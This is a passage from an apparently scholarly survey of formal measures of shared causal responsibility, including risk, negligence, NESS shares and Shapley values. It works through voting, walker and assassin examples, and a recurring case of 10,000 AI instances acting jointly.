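| Risk taken | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Negligence | 0 | 0.8 |

Keeping going scores better on the guaranteed-likelihood measure because the deer might move, while swerving scores better on the worst-case measure because the deer might stay. The risk measure is positive for both choices. If the deer would have moved, swerving created an unnecessary 10 percent chance of a crash. If it would have stayed, keeping going raised the chance of a crash from 10 percent to certainty, an increase of 0.9. Subtracting the unavoidable risk of 0.1 gives keeping going a negligence of 0.8.

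The measures also disagree about someone who pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Strict causation and the guaranteed-likelihood measure both give 0, because they use the true state of the gun. The other three give 1, because as far as the shooter knew, the gun might have been loaded. Heitzig and Hiller prefer this result because they think luck should not affect a person's responsibility.

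The risk measure has a simpler yes-or-no counterpart in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), where an agent anticipates responsibility if some possible behavior of its environment would make it responsible. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) notes that attributing responsibility for what happened requires knowing everyone's strategies, which is hard when some of the agents are human, whereas anticipating it requires only a list of what they could do.

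### Majority votes and lotteries

Heitzig and Hiller test the measures on elections in which one option is ethically undesirable. In the simplest election, an odd number N of people vote simultaneously for either the bad option or an acceptable one. Under strict causation and the guaranteed-likelihood measure, a group is responsible only if more than N/2 of its members vote for the bad option, since fewer votes would not guarantee that it wins. Under the worst-case measure, only a group that contains a majority of the voters can be responsible, because the remaining voters could otherwise elect the bad option by themselves.

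The risk and negligence measures give 1 to everyone who votes for the bad option, whatever the actual margin, because the other voters might have split evenly and left that one vote to decide the election. If Mr. B was the bad option in the 11–0 election, each of his voters gets 1, compared with a degree of responsibility of 1/6. A voter who supported him would get 1 even if he had lost, just like the person with the unloaded gun. The measures do not depend on predictions of how others will vote, so a poll that forecasts a landslide does not lower a voter's score.

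For a single majority vote, then, every value is either 0 or 1. Intermediate values appear when chance plays a part. In a "random dictator" election, a lottery picks one of N people's ballots to decide the result. A group that casts u votes for the bad option raises the likelihood of that option by u/N, whatever the others do. All four measures therefore give the group u/N, and a single voter 1/N. Strict causation gives 0 unless all N people vote for the bad option, since any ballot for another option leaves some chance of avoiding it.

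Heitzig and Hiller also imagine countries voting on a limit for greenhouse gas emissions, with the median proposal taking effect. A higher limit makes it more likely that part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, passes a point of no return. Under the risk and negligence measures, a country's responsibility equals the probability of passing such a point under the limit it proposed. A country that proposes a limit with a 30 percent chance of this has a responsibility of 0.3, even if the vote results in a much lower limit.

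### The measures in the threshold case

If one of the 10,000 instances acts without seeing what the others do, we can work out its responsibility by putting its choice first in the tree and treating the choices of the other 9,999 as possibilities without probabilities.

| Measure | Any one enough (T = 1) | Majority needed (T = 5,001) | All needed (T = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
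| Raised guaranteed likelihood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised worst-case likelihood | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk taken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If T = 1, acting makes the outcome certain, so both strict causation and the guaranteed-likelihood measure give 1. At higher thresholds they give 0, because the other instances could still all refrain. The worst-case measure gives 0 at the two lower thresholds, because the others could cause the outcome without this instance and the worst-case likelihood is therefore already 1. It gives 1 only when all 10,000 must act, because this instance then raises that likelihood from 0 to 1.

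The guaranteed-likelihood measure therefore in effect tests whether the act was sufficient alone, and the worst-case measure tests whether it was necessary. Neither measure assigns responsibility to an individual in the majority case, just as neither test identifies a cause among the three walkers. Heitzig and Hiller note that these measures do assign responsibility to each pair of walkers. With 10,000 instances and a threshold of 5,001, the guaranteed-likelihood measure assigns responsibility to any 5,001 acting instances together, and the worst-case measure to any 5,000, which is also the size of a cause under Halpern's modified definition.

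The risk measure is 1 in every column because the instance is always decisive in the scenario where exactly T − 1 others act. Refraining carries no risk, so negligence is also 1. An instance gets 0 under these measures only if it can rule out being decisive, for example because it can see that the outcome has already happened.

This eliminates dodging, but the measures then give the same result for a surplus of one as for a surplus of 9,999. They also give a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one. If the instances are copies that almost always act alike, it may be extremely improbable that exactly 5,000 of the other 9,999 act, but an instance that acts in the majority case still gets 1. Heitzig and Hiller let the modeler leave out possibilities that the agent could reasonably have ruled out. An instance's responsibility could then drop from 1 to 0 if the modeler decides that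 an even split is too unlikely to include.

A different weakness of strict causation and the guaranteed-likelihood measure is that they depend on the order of the choices. Suppose all 10,000 instances act one after another, without seeing each other's acts, and the tree follows this order. If the threshold is 5,001, the 5,001st act makes the outcome certain, so the instance that performs it gets 1 and all the others get 0. If the acts are practically simultaneous, the order is arbitrary, and Heitzig and Hiller consider it a defect that changing the order moves responsibility from one agent to another.

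### Voids and unavoidable responsibility

Heitzig and Hiller compare the measures against a list of axioms, or properties that a good measure might have. One axiom forbids responsibility voids, which are cases where a bad outcome was avoidable and nothing was left to chance or unknown facts, yet no agent or group bears any responsibility for it. Another requires that every agent and group have some way to avoid responsibility. Both seem reasonable, but the measures that properly account for what agents could know satisfy only one of them.

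This matters little in the threshold case, because an agent can always stay blameless by refraining, but it matters when every option might turn out badly. Suppose an election has one bad candidate and several acceptable ones. A voter who supports one acceptable candidate may find that only another could have beaten the bad one. In a large election, the risk measure therefore gives each individual voter a responsibility of 1, however they vote. The negligence measure subtracts this unavoidable risk and gives each individual voter 0, including those who voted for the bad candidate. The problem disappears under approval voting, where a voter can support everyone except the bad candidate.

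Hiller and colleagues show that this kind of conflict does not depend on the particular formulas. They add the requirement that an agent get the same value for the same choice in situations it cannot tell apart. Their first proof uses two self-driving cars that approach each other and crash unless both move to their left or both to their right. The second car chooses without knowing what the first has done. Suppose a choice must get the full value of 1 if it makes a crash certain and the alternative would have prevented it. Moving right then gets 1 if the first car went left, and moving left gets 1 if the first car went right. Since the second car cannot tell these situations apart, each choice must get 1 in both, and the car cannot avoid responsibility.

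The second proof concerns voids. An agent decides whether to warm the planet without knowing whether an ice age is coming that the warming would prevent. If one of the two options must be blameless, that option still leads to disaster in one of the two cases, and then nobody is responsible. The axiom against voids does not cover this example, because it involves an unknown fact of nature, so the example shows only that requiring a blameless option conflicts with a somewhat broader ban on voids.

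| Measure | No voids | Responsibility always avoidable | Same value in situations the agent cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | yes | yes | no |
| Raised guaranteed likelihood | yes | yes | no |
| Raised worst-case likelihood | no | yes | yes |
| Risk taken | yes | no | yes |
| Negligence | no | yes | yes |

Hiller and colleagues are reluctant to give up the requirement in the last column, because they think responsibility should not depend on facts outside the agent's knowledge. That leaves a choice between the risk measure, under which people are sometimes to blame whatever they do, and the negligence measure, under which sometimes nobody is to blame. Voids can also arise in other frameworks that include agents' knowledge. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses the term "epistemic gap" for outcomes for which no agent is responsible when responsibility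 depends on what agents know how to bring about.

An agent can sometimes escape the dilemma by finding out more. Heitzig and Hiller describe humanity around 1970 as knowing that its emissions could change the climate, but not whether the danger was warming or an ice age. If there was no way to find out, the worst-case measure gives humanity 0 whatever it did. If research could have settled the question and humanity chose not to do it, the measure gives 1, because skipping the research raised the worst-case likelihood from 0 to 1. This reasoning resembles the lawyer's argument that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, but it does not require a probability for what the check would have found.

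### Combining several contributions

Adding up the values for each choice, as Heitzig and Hiller do, can give a total above 1. Suppose a committee first votes on whether to amend a bad proposal and, if the amendment fails, on whether to replace it. A member who supports the bad proposal both times gets 2 under the risk and negligence measures. Hiller and colleagues therefore separate the value of each choice from the rule that combines the values. An average would stay below 1, but it would let a group dilute its responsibility, since adding a contribution of 0.1 to one of 0.9 would lower the result to 0.5. They recommend a modified product instead:

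responsibility = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₘ),

where r₁ to rₘ are the values of the individual choices. If an operator twice ignores a warning that a machine has a 90 percent chance of breaking down, the operator's responsibility is 0.9 after the first time and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 after the second. Hiller and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that is linear in each value, treats all agents and times alike, ignores contributions of 0, and gives 1 whenever any single contribution is 1.

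The rule works less well when many small contributions together make an outcome certain. Suppose 10,000 instances hold a random-dictator vote and all of them choose the bad option. Each contributes 1/10,000, and the sum is 1, as expected for a group that left no chance of avoiding the outcome. The modified product gives the group only 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

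## Shares counted from sufficient sets of acts

Braham and van Hees give each agent a share of a total fixed at one, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degrees and Heitzig and Hiller's risk values do not add up to a fixed total. To calculate the shares, they count how often each agent's act passes the NESS test, which requires the act to be a necessary element of a set of acts sufficient for the outcome.

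### The NESS test

The idea goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions and not from a single cause. A house fire, for example, needs a spark, oxygen and something to burn. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain in *Causation* that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied this idea to particular events in 1959. In their view, a condition can be necessary simply because it completes a set of jointly sufficient conditions, even if other complete sets were also present.

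In 1965, J. L. Mackie introduced a similar idea, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A short circuit that starts a house fire is an example. It could not have burned the house down without oxygen, and something else could have started the fire. But Mackie used INUS conditions only to describe causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events. Richard Wright returned to Hart and Honoré's version and named it the NESS test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer who did not know their work, had arrived at much the same criterion in 1980.

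A decisive act was necessary for the outcome, whereas the NESS test requires only that an act was necessary for some set of conditions to be sufficient. When only one minimal sufficient set was present, both tests identify the same causes, because the outcome needed every element of that set. They differ when there were several such sets, as with the three walkers and the tree trunk, where any two walkers form a sufficient pair. Neither member of a pair can lift the trunk alone, so each walker is a necessary element of two of the three pairs and passes the NESS test.

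The test has a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires only that the act be necessary for the set to be sufficient. The strong version requires this of every act in the set, so the set must be minimal. Suppose a child picks up twigs while the walkers lift. The weak version allows the set of two walkers and the child because each walker is necessary, while the strong version excludes it because the child is not. The child is not a cause under either version. Both versions always identify the same acts as causes, provided that "sufficient" means sufficient whatever everyone else does. If an act is necessary for a larger set to be sufficient, removing the superfluous acts one by one leaves a minimal sufficient set that still contains it.

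In monotone models, an additional act can never prevent the outcome. *AUDITA* (2026), which deals with tracing failures in systems of AI agents, proves that in these models an act passes the NESS test exactly when it belongs to some cause under Halpern's modified definition. Preventing the outcome requires removing at least one act from every sufficient set, since any set left intact would still produce it. If an act by any one of 10,000 instances is enough to produce the outcome, there are 10,000 sufficient sets of one act each, and the only cause under Halpern's definition is the set of all 10,000 acts.

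Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose a decision needs 20 votes, and X casts a block of 20 in favor while Y casts a block of 10. X's block is enough without Y's, so Y seems superfluous in every set. Wright still counts Y as a cause by describing X's block as "at least 10 votes", which makes 20 when added to Y's. He argues that who supplied which votes cannot matter to causation. If two people had cast X's votes in blocks of 10, Y would have been one of three contributors, any two of whom would have been enough. Puppe applies the test to each actual contribution without redescribing it, so she does not count Y as a cause. Braham and van Hees reach a result like Wright's for amounts of a pollutant, which they split into equal units before counting.

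### From counting sets to shares

Braham and van Hees accept that a single causal contribution has no size, because an act either passes the NESS test for an outcome or fails it. In their example, five voters hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. If only the first two support it, it passes with 55. The first voter has more votes, but each needed the other, so neither was more of a cause than the other.

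The number of contributions, however, can vary. Suppose an outcome requires either act *a* and at least one of acts *b*, *c* and *d*, or all three of *b*, *c* and *d*. If all four acts occur, none is decisive. But *a* is a necessary element of six sufficient sets, and each of the others is a necessary element of only two. Braham and van Hees conclude that *a* made a larger overall contribution, though they avoid saying that it was "more of a cause". They call this quantity empirical because the sets contain only acts that people actually performed. But the outcome happened only once, and they count combinations that would have been enough for it, so the count may not measure the size of anything.

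They define two indices. An act is critical in a sufficient set if the set would not be sufficient without it. Let |Mᵢ| be the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain agent i's act, and |Cᵢ| the number of all sufficient sets in which that act is critical. Only acts that were actually performed can belong to these sets. The indices are

αᵢ = |Mᵢ| / (|M₁| + … + |Mₙ|)

βᵢ = |Cᵢ| / (|C₁| + … + |Cₙ|).

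Alpha corresponds to the strong NESS test and beta to the weak one. Dividing by the total makes the agents' shares add up to 1 under each index, and an act that fails the NESS test gets 0. In the example with four acts, alpha gives *a* a share of 1/3 and each of the others 2/9, while beta gives *a* 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. Braham and van Hees prefer beta, so "NESS share" means beta from here on.

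### A committee on which the indices disagree

They defend this preference with the example of a five-member committee. A proposal passes if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it.

The five minimal sufficient sets are member 1 alone and the four possible groups of three from members 2 to 5. Member 1 therefore belongs to one set and each of the others to three, for a total of 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 memberships. Alpha gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13.

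For beta, member 1's vote is critical whenever the set includes at most two of the others, because three of them would be enough without member 1. There is one such set with none of the others, four with one of them and six with two, which makes 11. Any other member's vote is critical only in sets of exactly three members that leave out member 1, and each of the four other members belongs to three such sets. The total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23.

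Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/3 for all five members, because two others must switch their votes before any one member becomes decisive. Member 1 becomes decisive if two of the others switch, since only two votes then remain besides member 1's. Member 2 becomes decisive if member 1 and one of members 3 to 5 switch, since the proposal then has exactly the three votes it needs.

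| | Minimal sets | Alpha | Sets where critical | Beta | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1/13 | 11 | 11/23 | 1/3 |
| Each other member | 3 | 3/13 | 3 | 3/23 | 1/3 |

Member 1's share is a third of anyone else's under alpha and nearly four times anyone else's under beta. Braham and van Hees reject alpha because member 1 can achieve anything the others can, and can do it alone. It would be odd if this greater ability reduced member 1's contribution. The degree of responsibility does not rank member 1 below the others, but it also does not distinguish a member who could pass the proposal alone from one who needed two allies.

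A defender of alpha could reply that ten of member 1's eleven sets include votes that were not needed to make the set sufficient, so beta counts one contribution eleven times. Legal theorists usually require minimal sets for this kind of reason. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), which builds the NESS test into a program for ethical reasoning, also treats minimality as essential. Braham and van Hees find little justification for requiring minimality apart from the intuition that irrelevant acts should not count. They regard lifting a trunk while a child picks up twigs as a different event from lifting it without the child, even though the trunk rises either way.

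Irrelevant acts do not affect the shares under beta, even though it counts sets that are not minimal. Adding the child doubles each walker's count from two to four, because every set in which a walker is critical now appears once with the child and once without. The child's count is 0, so the walkers still get 1/3 each. Counting non-minimal sets changes the shares only when the additional acts could themselves have mattered, as the votes of members 2 to 5 could. The choice between the indices therefore depends on whether an act contributes more by being enough in many different combinations than by being enough in one.

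### The link to voting power

Political scientists had already developed similar formulas to measure the power of each member of a voting body. The Penrose–Banzhaf index counts how often a member could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving it. Manfred Holler's 1982 index counts only the minimal winning coalitions that a member belongs to. If each performed act counts as a player and each sufficient set as a winning coalition, alpha equals Holler's index and beta equals the Penrose–Banzhaf index after the values are scaled to add up to one.

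An index of voting power covers everyone who has a vote, while a NESS share covers only those who acted to bring the outcome about. Under majority rule, each of eleven voters has 1/11 of the power on the normalized index, however they vote. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters has a NESS share of 1/6 and each of Mr. G's voters has 0.

A person can also have a share without the power to prevent the outcome. Member 2 of the committee could neither pass the proposal alone nor stop it once the others had voted, but still has a share of 3/23. The political theorist Peter Morriss argues that people who can show they lacked power over an outcome are blameless. Braham and van Hees disagree, because someone who could not have prevented an outcome may still have helped cause it.

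Braham and van Hees also warn against reading the shares as degrees of responsibility. Suppose a junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have had to obey instead, stands by in silence. The execution required both the order and the silence, so each officer has a share of 1/2. But they consider the senior officer clearly more responsible, because that officer had the authority to stop the execution.

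Luck can also separate the two. In the earlier example, voters A to E have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. If A, B and C support a harmful proposal, it passes with 70. C's votes are not critical in any sufficient set, because A and B have enough without them and neither could win with C alone, so C's share is 0. If D had also voted for the proposal, C's vote would have been critical in the set of A, C and D, and C's share would have been 1/10. An additional supporter raises C's share here, but lowers everyone's share when all votes count equally. Braham and van Hees suggest that blame may require only that C's vote would have contributed under some possible pattern of votes, which is close to Heitzig and Hiller's measure of risk.

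Another index of voting power, based on the Shapley value, also yields shares. Braham and van Hees do not adopt it because its usual derivation assumes that the values in two separate games can be added when the games are combined. They see no reason to expect causal contributions to add in this way, since combining two situations creates a new causal structure.

### Equal shares in the threshold case

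In the threshold case, where all n agents act and any T of them are enough, an act is critical only in a set of exactly T acts. To form such a set around a given agent, one chooses the other T − 1 members from the remaining n − 1 agents. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient C(n − 1, T − 1). A set of exactly T acts is also minimal, so the number is the same for both indices. Since it is the same for every agent as well, it cancels out when divided by the total:

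C(n − 1, T − 1) / [n × C(n − 1, T − 1)] = 1/n.

Each of the 10,000 AI instances has a share of 1/10,000 whether the threshold for the outcome was one instance, a majority, or all of them. Any measure that treats identical agents alike and whose shares always sum to one must give this result. The share therefore contains no information about the surplus. If 10,000 instances each supply an indispensable piece of a key, each has the same share as if all of them had published the same secret file at once.

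This can be an advantage when nobody knows the threshold. In *Corey v. Havener*, a Massachusetts case from 1902, two motorcycles startled a horse. Wright and Puppe doubt that anyone could have proved how much noise it took, and the court required only that each motorcycle had contributed. If the two were equally loud and together loud enough, each has a NESS share of 1/2, whether one alone would have startled the horse or it took both.

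The threshold reappears if the values are not made to add up to one. The Penrose–Banzhaf value before normalization is the number of sets in which an act is critical divided by the number of all possible sets of the other agents:

C(n − 1, T − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the probability that the act would be decisive if a separate fair coin flip determined whether each other agent acts. For the committee, it is 11/16 for member 1 and 3/16 for each of the others.

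| Case | NESS share | Penrose–Banzhaf value before normalization | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assassins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three walkers | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The 11–0 vote | 1/11 | about 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Instances, any one enough | 1/10,000 | practically 0 | 1/10,000 |
| Instances, majority needed | 1/10,000 | about 0.008 | 1/5,000 |
| Instances, all needed | 1/10,000 | practically 0 | 1 |

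The unnormalized value is highest when about half the instances are needed, as in a majority vote, because 9,999 coin tosses are likely to split almost evenly. When any one instance is enough, an act is decisive only if none of the others act, and when all are needed, only if all the others do. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/2⁹⁹⁹⁹. The value makes little sense as a measure of what an instance contributed when all 10,000 were needed, because all of them acted and each was in fact decisive. The coin tosses describe the power an agent would have if nothing were known about the others, but after the event their acts are known.

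### Preemption and the meaning of "sufficient"

The NESS test is harder to apply when one cause preempts another. For example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone is not. The test therefore counts the poisoning as a cause, although it did not contribute to her death.

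Wright answers that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that this condition adds nothing to the set's sufficiency in the ordinary sense. If Pamela drinks the poison, either it kills her or she is already dead when it takes effect, so she ends up dead in both cases. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since one could add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

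Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, trace the problem to two meanings of "sufficient". Conditions are lawfully sufficient if the outcome follows from them together with the laws of nature. By this standard, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are sufficient for the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause that height. To exclude such cases, Wright needs causal sufficiency. Fumerton and Kress see a risk of circularity, because the test would define a cause using a kind of sufficiency that we can understand only if we already know what causation is.

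Wright and Puppe explain causal sufficiency through causal laws, which run in one direction, from conditions to effect. A set is causally sufficient only if it fulfills every condition of such a law. A fire that reaches a house after another fire has destroyed it does not fulfill the conditions for burning down a house, because no house is left to burn. The poison in Pamela's body likewise never completed the process by which it kills.

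Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses the equations of a structural causal model as the causal laws. A set of values is sufficient for E = e if it gives E that value through E's own equation, whatever values the other variables take. An actual value C = c is then a direct NESS cause of E = e if there are other actual values W = w such that:

- C = c and W = w are together sufficient for E = e, and
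- W = w alone is not.

C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C = c to E = e. The model's equations already represent causal relations, so this definition does not explain causation in non-causal terms. But it is precise enough to compute which acts were causes in a given model.

In the model of the rock-throwing that includes variables for whose rock hits, Suzy's throw is a direct NESS cause of her rock hitting, which is a direct NESS cause of the bottle shattering. No such chain leads from Billy's throw to the shattering, because his rock did not hit. The test therefore correctly identifies Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as a cause of the shattering when both throw.

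The NESS test goes wrong if Suzy does not throw and Billy does. Because she does not throw, her rock does not hit, which allows Billy's rock to hit and shatter the bottle. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so under the test, Suzy's not throwing is a cause of the bottle breaking. Beckers calls this unacceptable.

In earlier work with Joost Vennekens, Beckers added a counterfactual condition: an act causes an outcome only if the alternative to the act would not also have been a NESS cause of that outcome. This rules out Suzy's restraint as a cause, but it also rules out real causes. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Not shooting would also have been a NESS cause of the death, because it would have caused the supervisor to shoot. The condition therefore implies that the trainee's shot, which killed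 the victim, did not cause the death.

The counterfactual NESS definition compares how an act and its alternative lead to the outcome. C = c is a cause of E = e if it is a NESS cause along some path of intermediate variables, and some alternative value of C would not have been a NESS cause of E = e along that path or any part of it. The trainee's shot is a cause because it kills directly, while not shooting would have led to the death only through the supervisor. Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason, since without it the bottle would have shattered through Billy's rock. But when only Billy throws, Suzy's not throwing is no longer a cause. It leads to the shattering along a path that includes the variables for both rocks, and throwing would have led to the shattering through the variable for her rock alone, which is part of that path.

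This is one of several ways to make the NESS test precise. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) combines six meanings of "sufficient" with two meanings of "necessary". Some of the twelve resulting definitions are equivalent and one can never be satisfied, which leaves six distinct ones, including Halpern's modified definition.

The counterfactual NESS definition determines only whether each act is a cause, but one can use it to decide which acts to include before counting sets. Suppose again that five requests are enough to bring down a server, and that five instances send theirs at noon and the other 9,995 an hour later. If the model includes only who sent a request, each of the 10,000 instances has a NESS share of 1/10,000. If it also includes which requests took effect, the later requests are not causes and are excluded. All five remaining requests were necessary, so each of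 the first five instances has a share of 1/5 and each of the others has 0.

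## Shares from the Shapley value

The Shapley value is another way to divide a fixed total, besides the NESS share. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for groups whose members earn something together. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's earnings when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

### Adding the agents in every order

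Take a finite set of n distinct agents, and let v(S) be the worth of a group S. To divide causation, v(S) can be 1 if the acts of the group's members are enough for the outcome and 0 if they are not. The Shapley share of agent i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and Pᵢ contains the agents who come before i in that order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

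If the three walkers join one by one, the trunk rises when the second joins. Each walker is second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. In the threshold case, the agent in position T completes the first sufficient group and gets the full value of 1 for that order. Each of the n agents is in position T in 1/n of the orders, so each has a share of 1/n.

The orders are only a way of calculating, since the walkers all lifted at once. Averaging over every order also avoids the arbitrary dependence on order that affects Heitzig and Hiller's measure of strict causation.

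### The committee again

The Shapley and NESS shares can differ when the agents are not interchangeable. On the five-member committee, a proposal passes with member 1's vote or with the votes of at least three of the other four, and all five vote for it. Member 1 completes a sufficient group by joining first, second or third, because at most two others have joined by then. If member 1 joins fourth or fifth, the others have already passed the proposal. Member 1's share is therefore 3/5, and the other four members split the remaining 2/5 equally, for 1/10 each.

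The NESS shares were 11/23 (about 0.48) and 3/23 (about 0.13). Both methods use the same sets, but the NESS share counts each set once, while the Shapley value weights a set S by the fraction of orders in which the agent joins after the other members of S and before everyone else. That fraction is (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!.

| Size of set | Sets where member 1 is critical | Weight of each set | Part of member 1's share |
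|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/5 |

Every other member is critical in three sets of size 3, so each has a share of 3 × 1/30 = 1/10. The one set in which member 1 passes the proposal alone counts for as much as the six sets that also contain two superfluous votes. The facts of the vote don't determine which weighting is right, because all five votes were cast together and no smaller group voted by itself.

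### A 1–0 win and a 100–99 win

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, the Shapley share distinguishes a 1–0 win from a 100–99 win. The only voter in the first election has a share of 1. In the second, the outcome needs all 100 winning votes, so the last of those voters to join completes the group. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a share of 1/100. The losing voters add nothing to any group and get 0.

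| Result | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 100–0 | 1/50 | 1/100 |

The Shapley share is the same in the last two elections, although the degree of responsibility differs. The NESS share gives the same three results as the Shapley share, so the difference between the first two elections comes from the fixed total, not from averaging over orders.

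### Dividing the blame of a group that could have coordinated

The same averaging works when v(S) measures something other than sufficiency. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) let v(S) be the blameworthiness of the group S. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier measure, which applies to one agent at a time, gives every fisherman a blameworthiness close to 0 because none of them expected to make a difference, even though the group is clearly to blame.

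Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what each group could have achieved by coordinating, for instance by imposing fines or installing sensors. Let δ be the amount by which a coordinated alternative would have lowered the probability of the outcome, and c its extra cost to the group, or 0 if it would have cost no more. The group's blameworthiness is

δ × (N − c)/N

for the alternative that makes this number highest. The parameter N determines how far cost excuses inaction. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating is so costly that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If a cheap system of fines would have saved the fish, it is close to 1.

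The Shapley value then divides the blameworthiness of the whole group among its members. If the fishermen are all alike and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each gets 1/100. This is still close to 0, but the hundred shares now add up to the group's blameworthiness.

A second example shows how the shares respond to beliefs and costs. A bill needs four of seven votes, and five members vote no. One of the five thought that each of the other six members had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. This member also thought that each member who applied social pressure could add 5 percentage points to everyone's chance, at a cost of 100, and that switching to yes would cost this member another 2,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

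| What changes | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3k points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others start at 40 percent | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| The member voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls but the member's rises slightly, because the member's own vote becomes more important. Even a member who voted yes gets some blame for not pressuring the others. Each row uses one member's beliefs and costs, so the members' figures need not add up to a common total unless a judge applies the same beliefs and costs to everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs those should be.

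### Responsibility before and after the event

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use trees of choices, as Heitzig and Hiller do, and define three kinds of responsibility for groups:

- **Forward:** the members could together guarantee from the start that the outcome will not happen.
- **Strategic backward:** at some point in the actual course of events, the members could still have guaranteed this, given what they knew.
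- **Causal backward:** the outcome would not have happened if the members had chosen differently and everyone else had kept to the same strategy.

In each case, a group counts as responsible only if no smaller group within it meets the condition. To divide the responsibility, Baier and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if S contains a responsible group and to 0 otherwise, then compute the Shapley value.

They apply this to a version of the earlier example in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with another gun. C knows what A and B have done, but B does not know whether A loaded the gun.

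| Kind of responsibility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if C would have shot anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if C would not have shot had A not loaded the gun | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

At the start, only C together with A or B can guarantee that the prisoner lives. Once A has loaded the gun and B has held fire, C can save the prisoner without help. In the last row, A could also have prevented the death, so two people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about A's responsibility if they disagree about what C would otherwise have done.

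The first row also shows how the Shapley value addresses Triantafyllou and colleagues' objection that the degree of responsibility ignores how many causes an agent takes part in. Each guard's smallest responsible group has two members, so a degree based on group size would be 1/2 for all three. The Shapley value gives C a larger share than the other two guards because C belongs to both groups.

Causal backward responsibility amounts to the but-for test applied to groups. If seven of eleven voters elect a candidate, any two of the seven could have reversed the result by switching sides, and each of the seven has a share of 1/7. (The paper prints 1/4, but seven equal shares that sum to 1 must each be 1/7.) Calculating shares from the groups of votes that were sufficient for the result gives the same values. An agent who completes a sufficient group in one ordering of the agents completes a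 group that could have prevented the outcome in the reverse ordering.

Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle. They object to treating Billy's miss as fixed, as Halpern's definition does, because nobody chose it. They would likewise hold two assassins responsible if both shot independently and physics determined whose bullet arrived first. The equal shares come from their choice of v, not from the Shapley value. If v counts only acts that took effect, Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0.

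Their approach has an odd consequence in the case where the bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. They point out that neither agent alone is causally responsible for the victim's survival. But the two together could have killed the victim by leaving out the antidote and adding the poison. The Shapley value therefore gives the bodyguard and the assassin 1/2 each. The shares must add up to 1 whenever all the agents together could have avoided the outcome, even if it is strange to credit any of them with it.

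Checking whether a given group is responsible takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. Computing the shares belongs to #P, the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem. The tree can be enormous, since 10,000 yes-or-no choices give it 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ endpoints. When the agents are interchangeable, however, symmetry makes the calculation unnecessary.

### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

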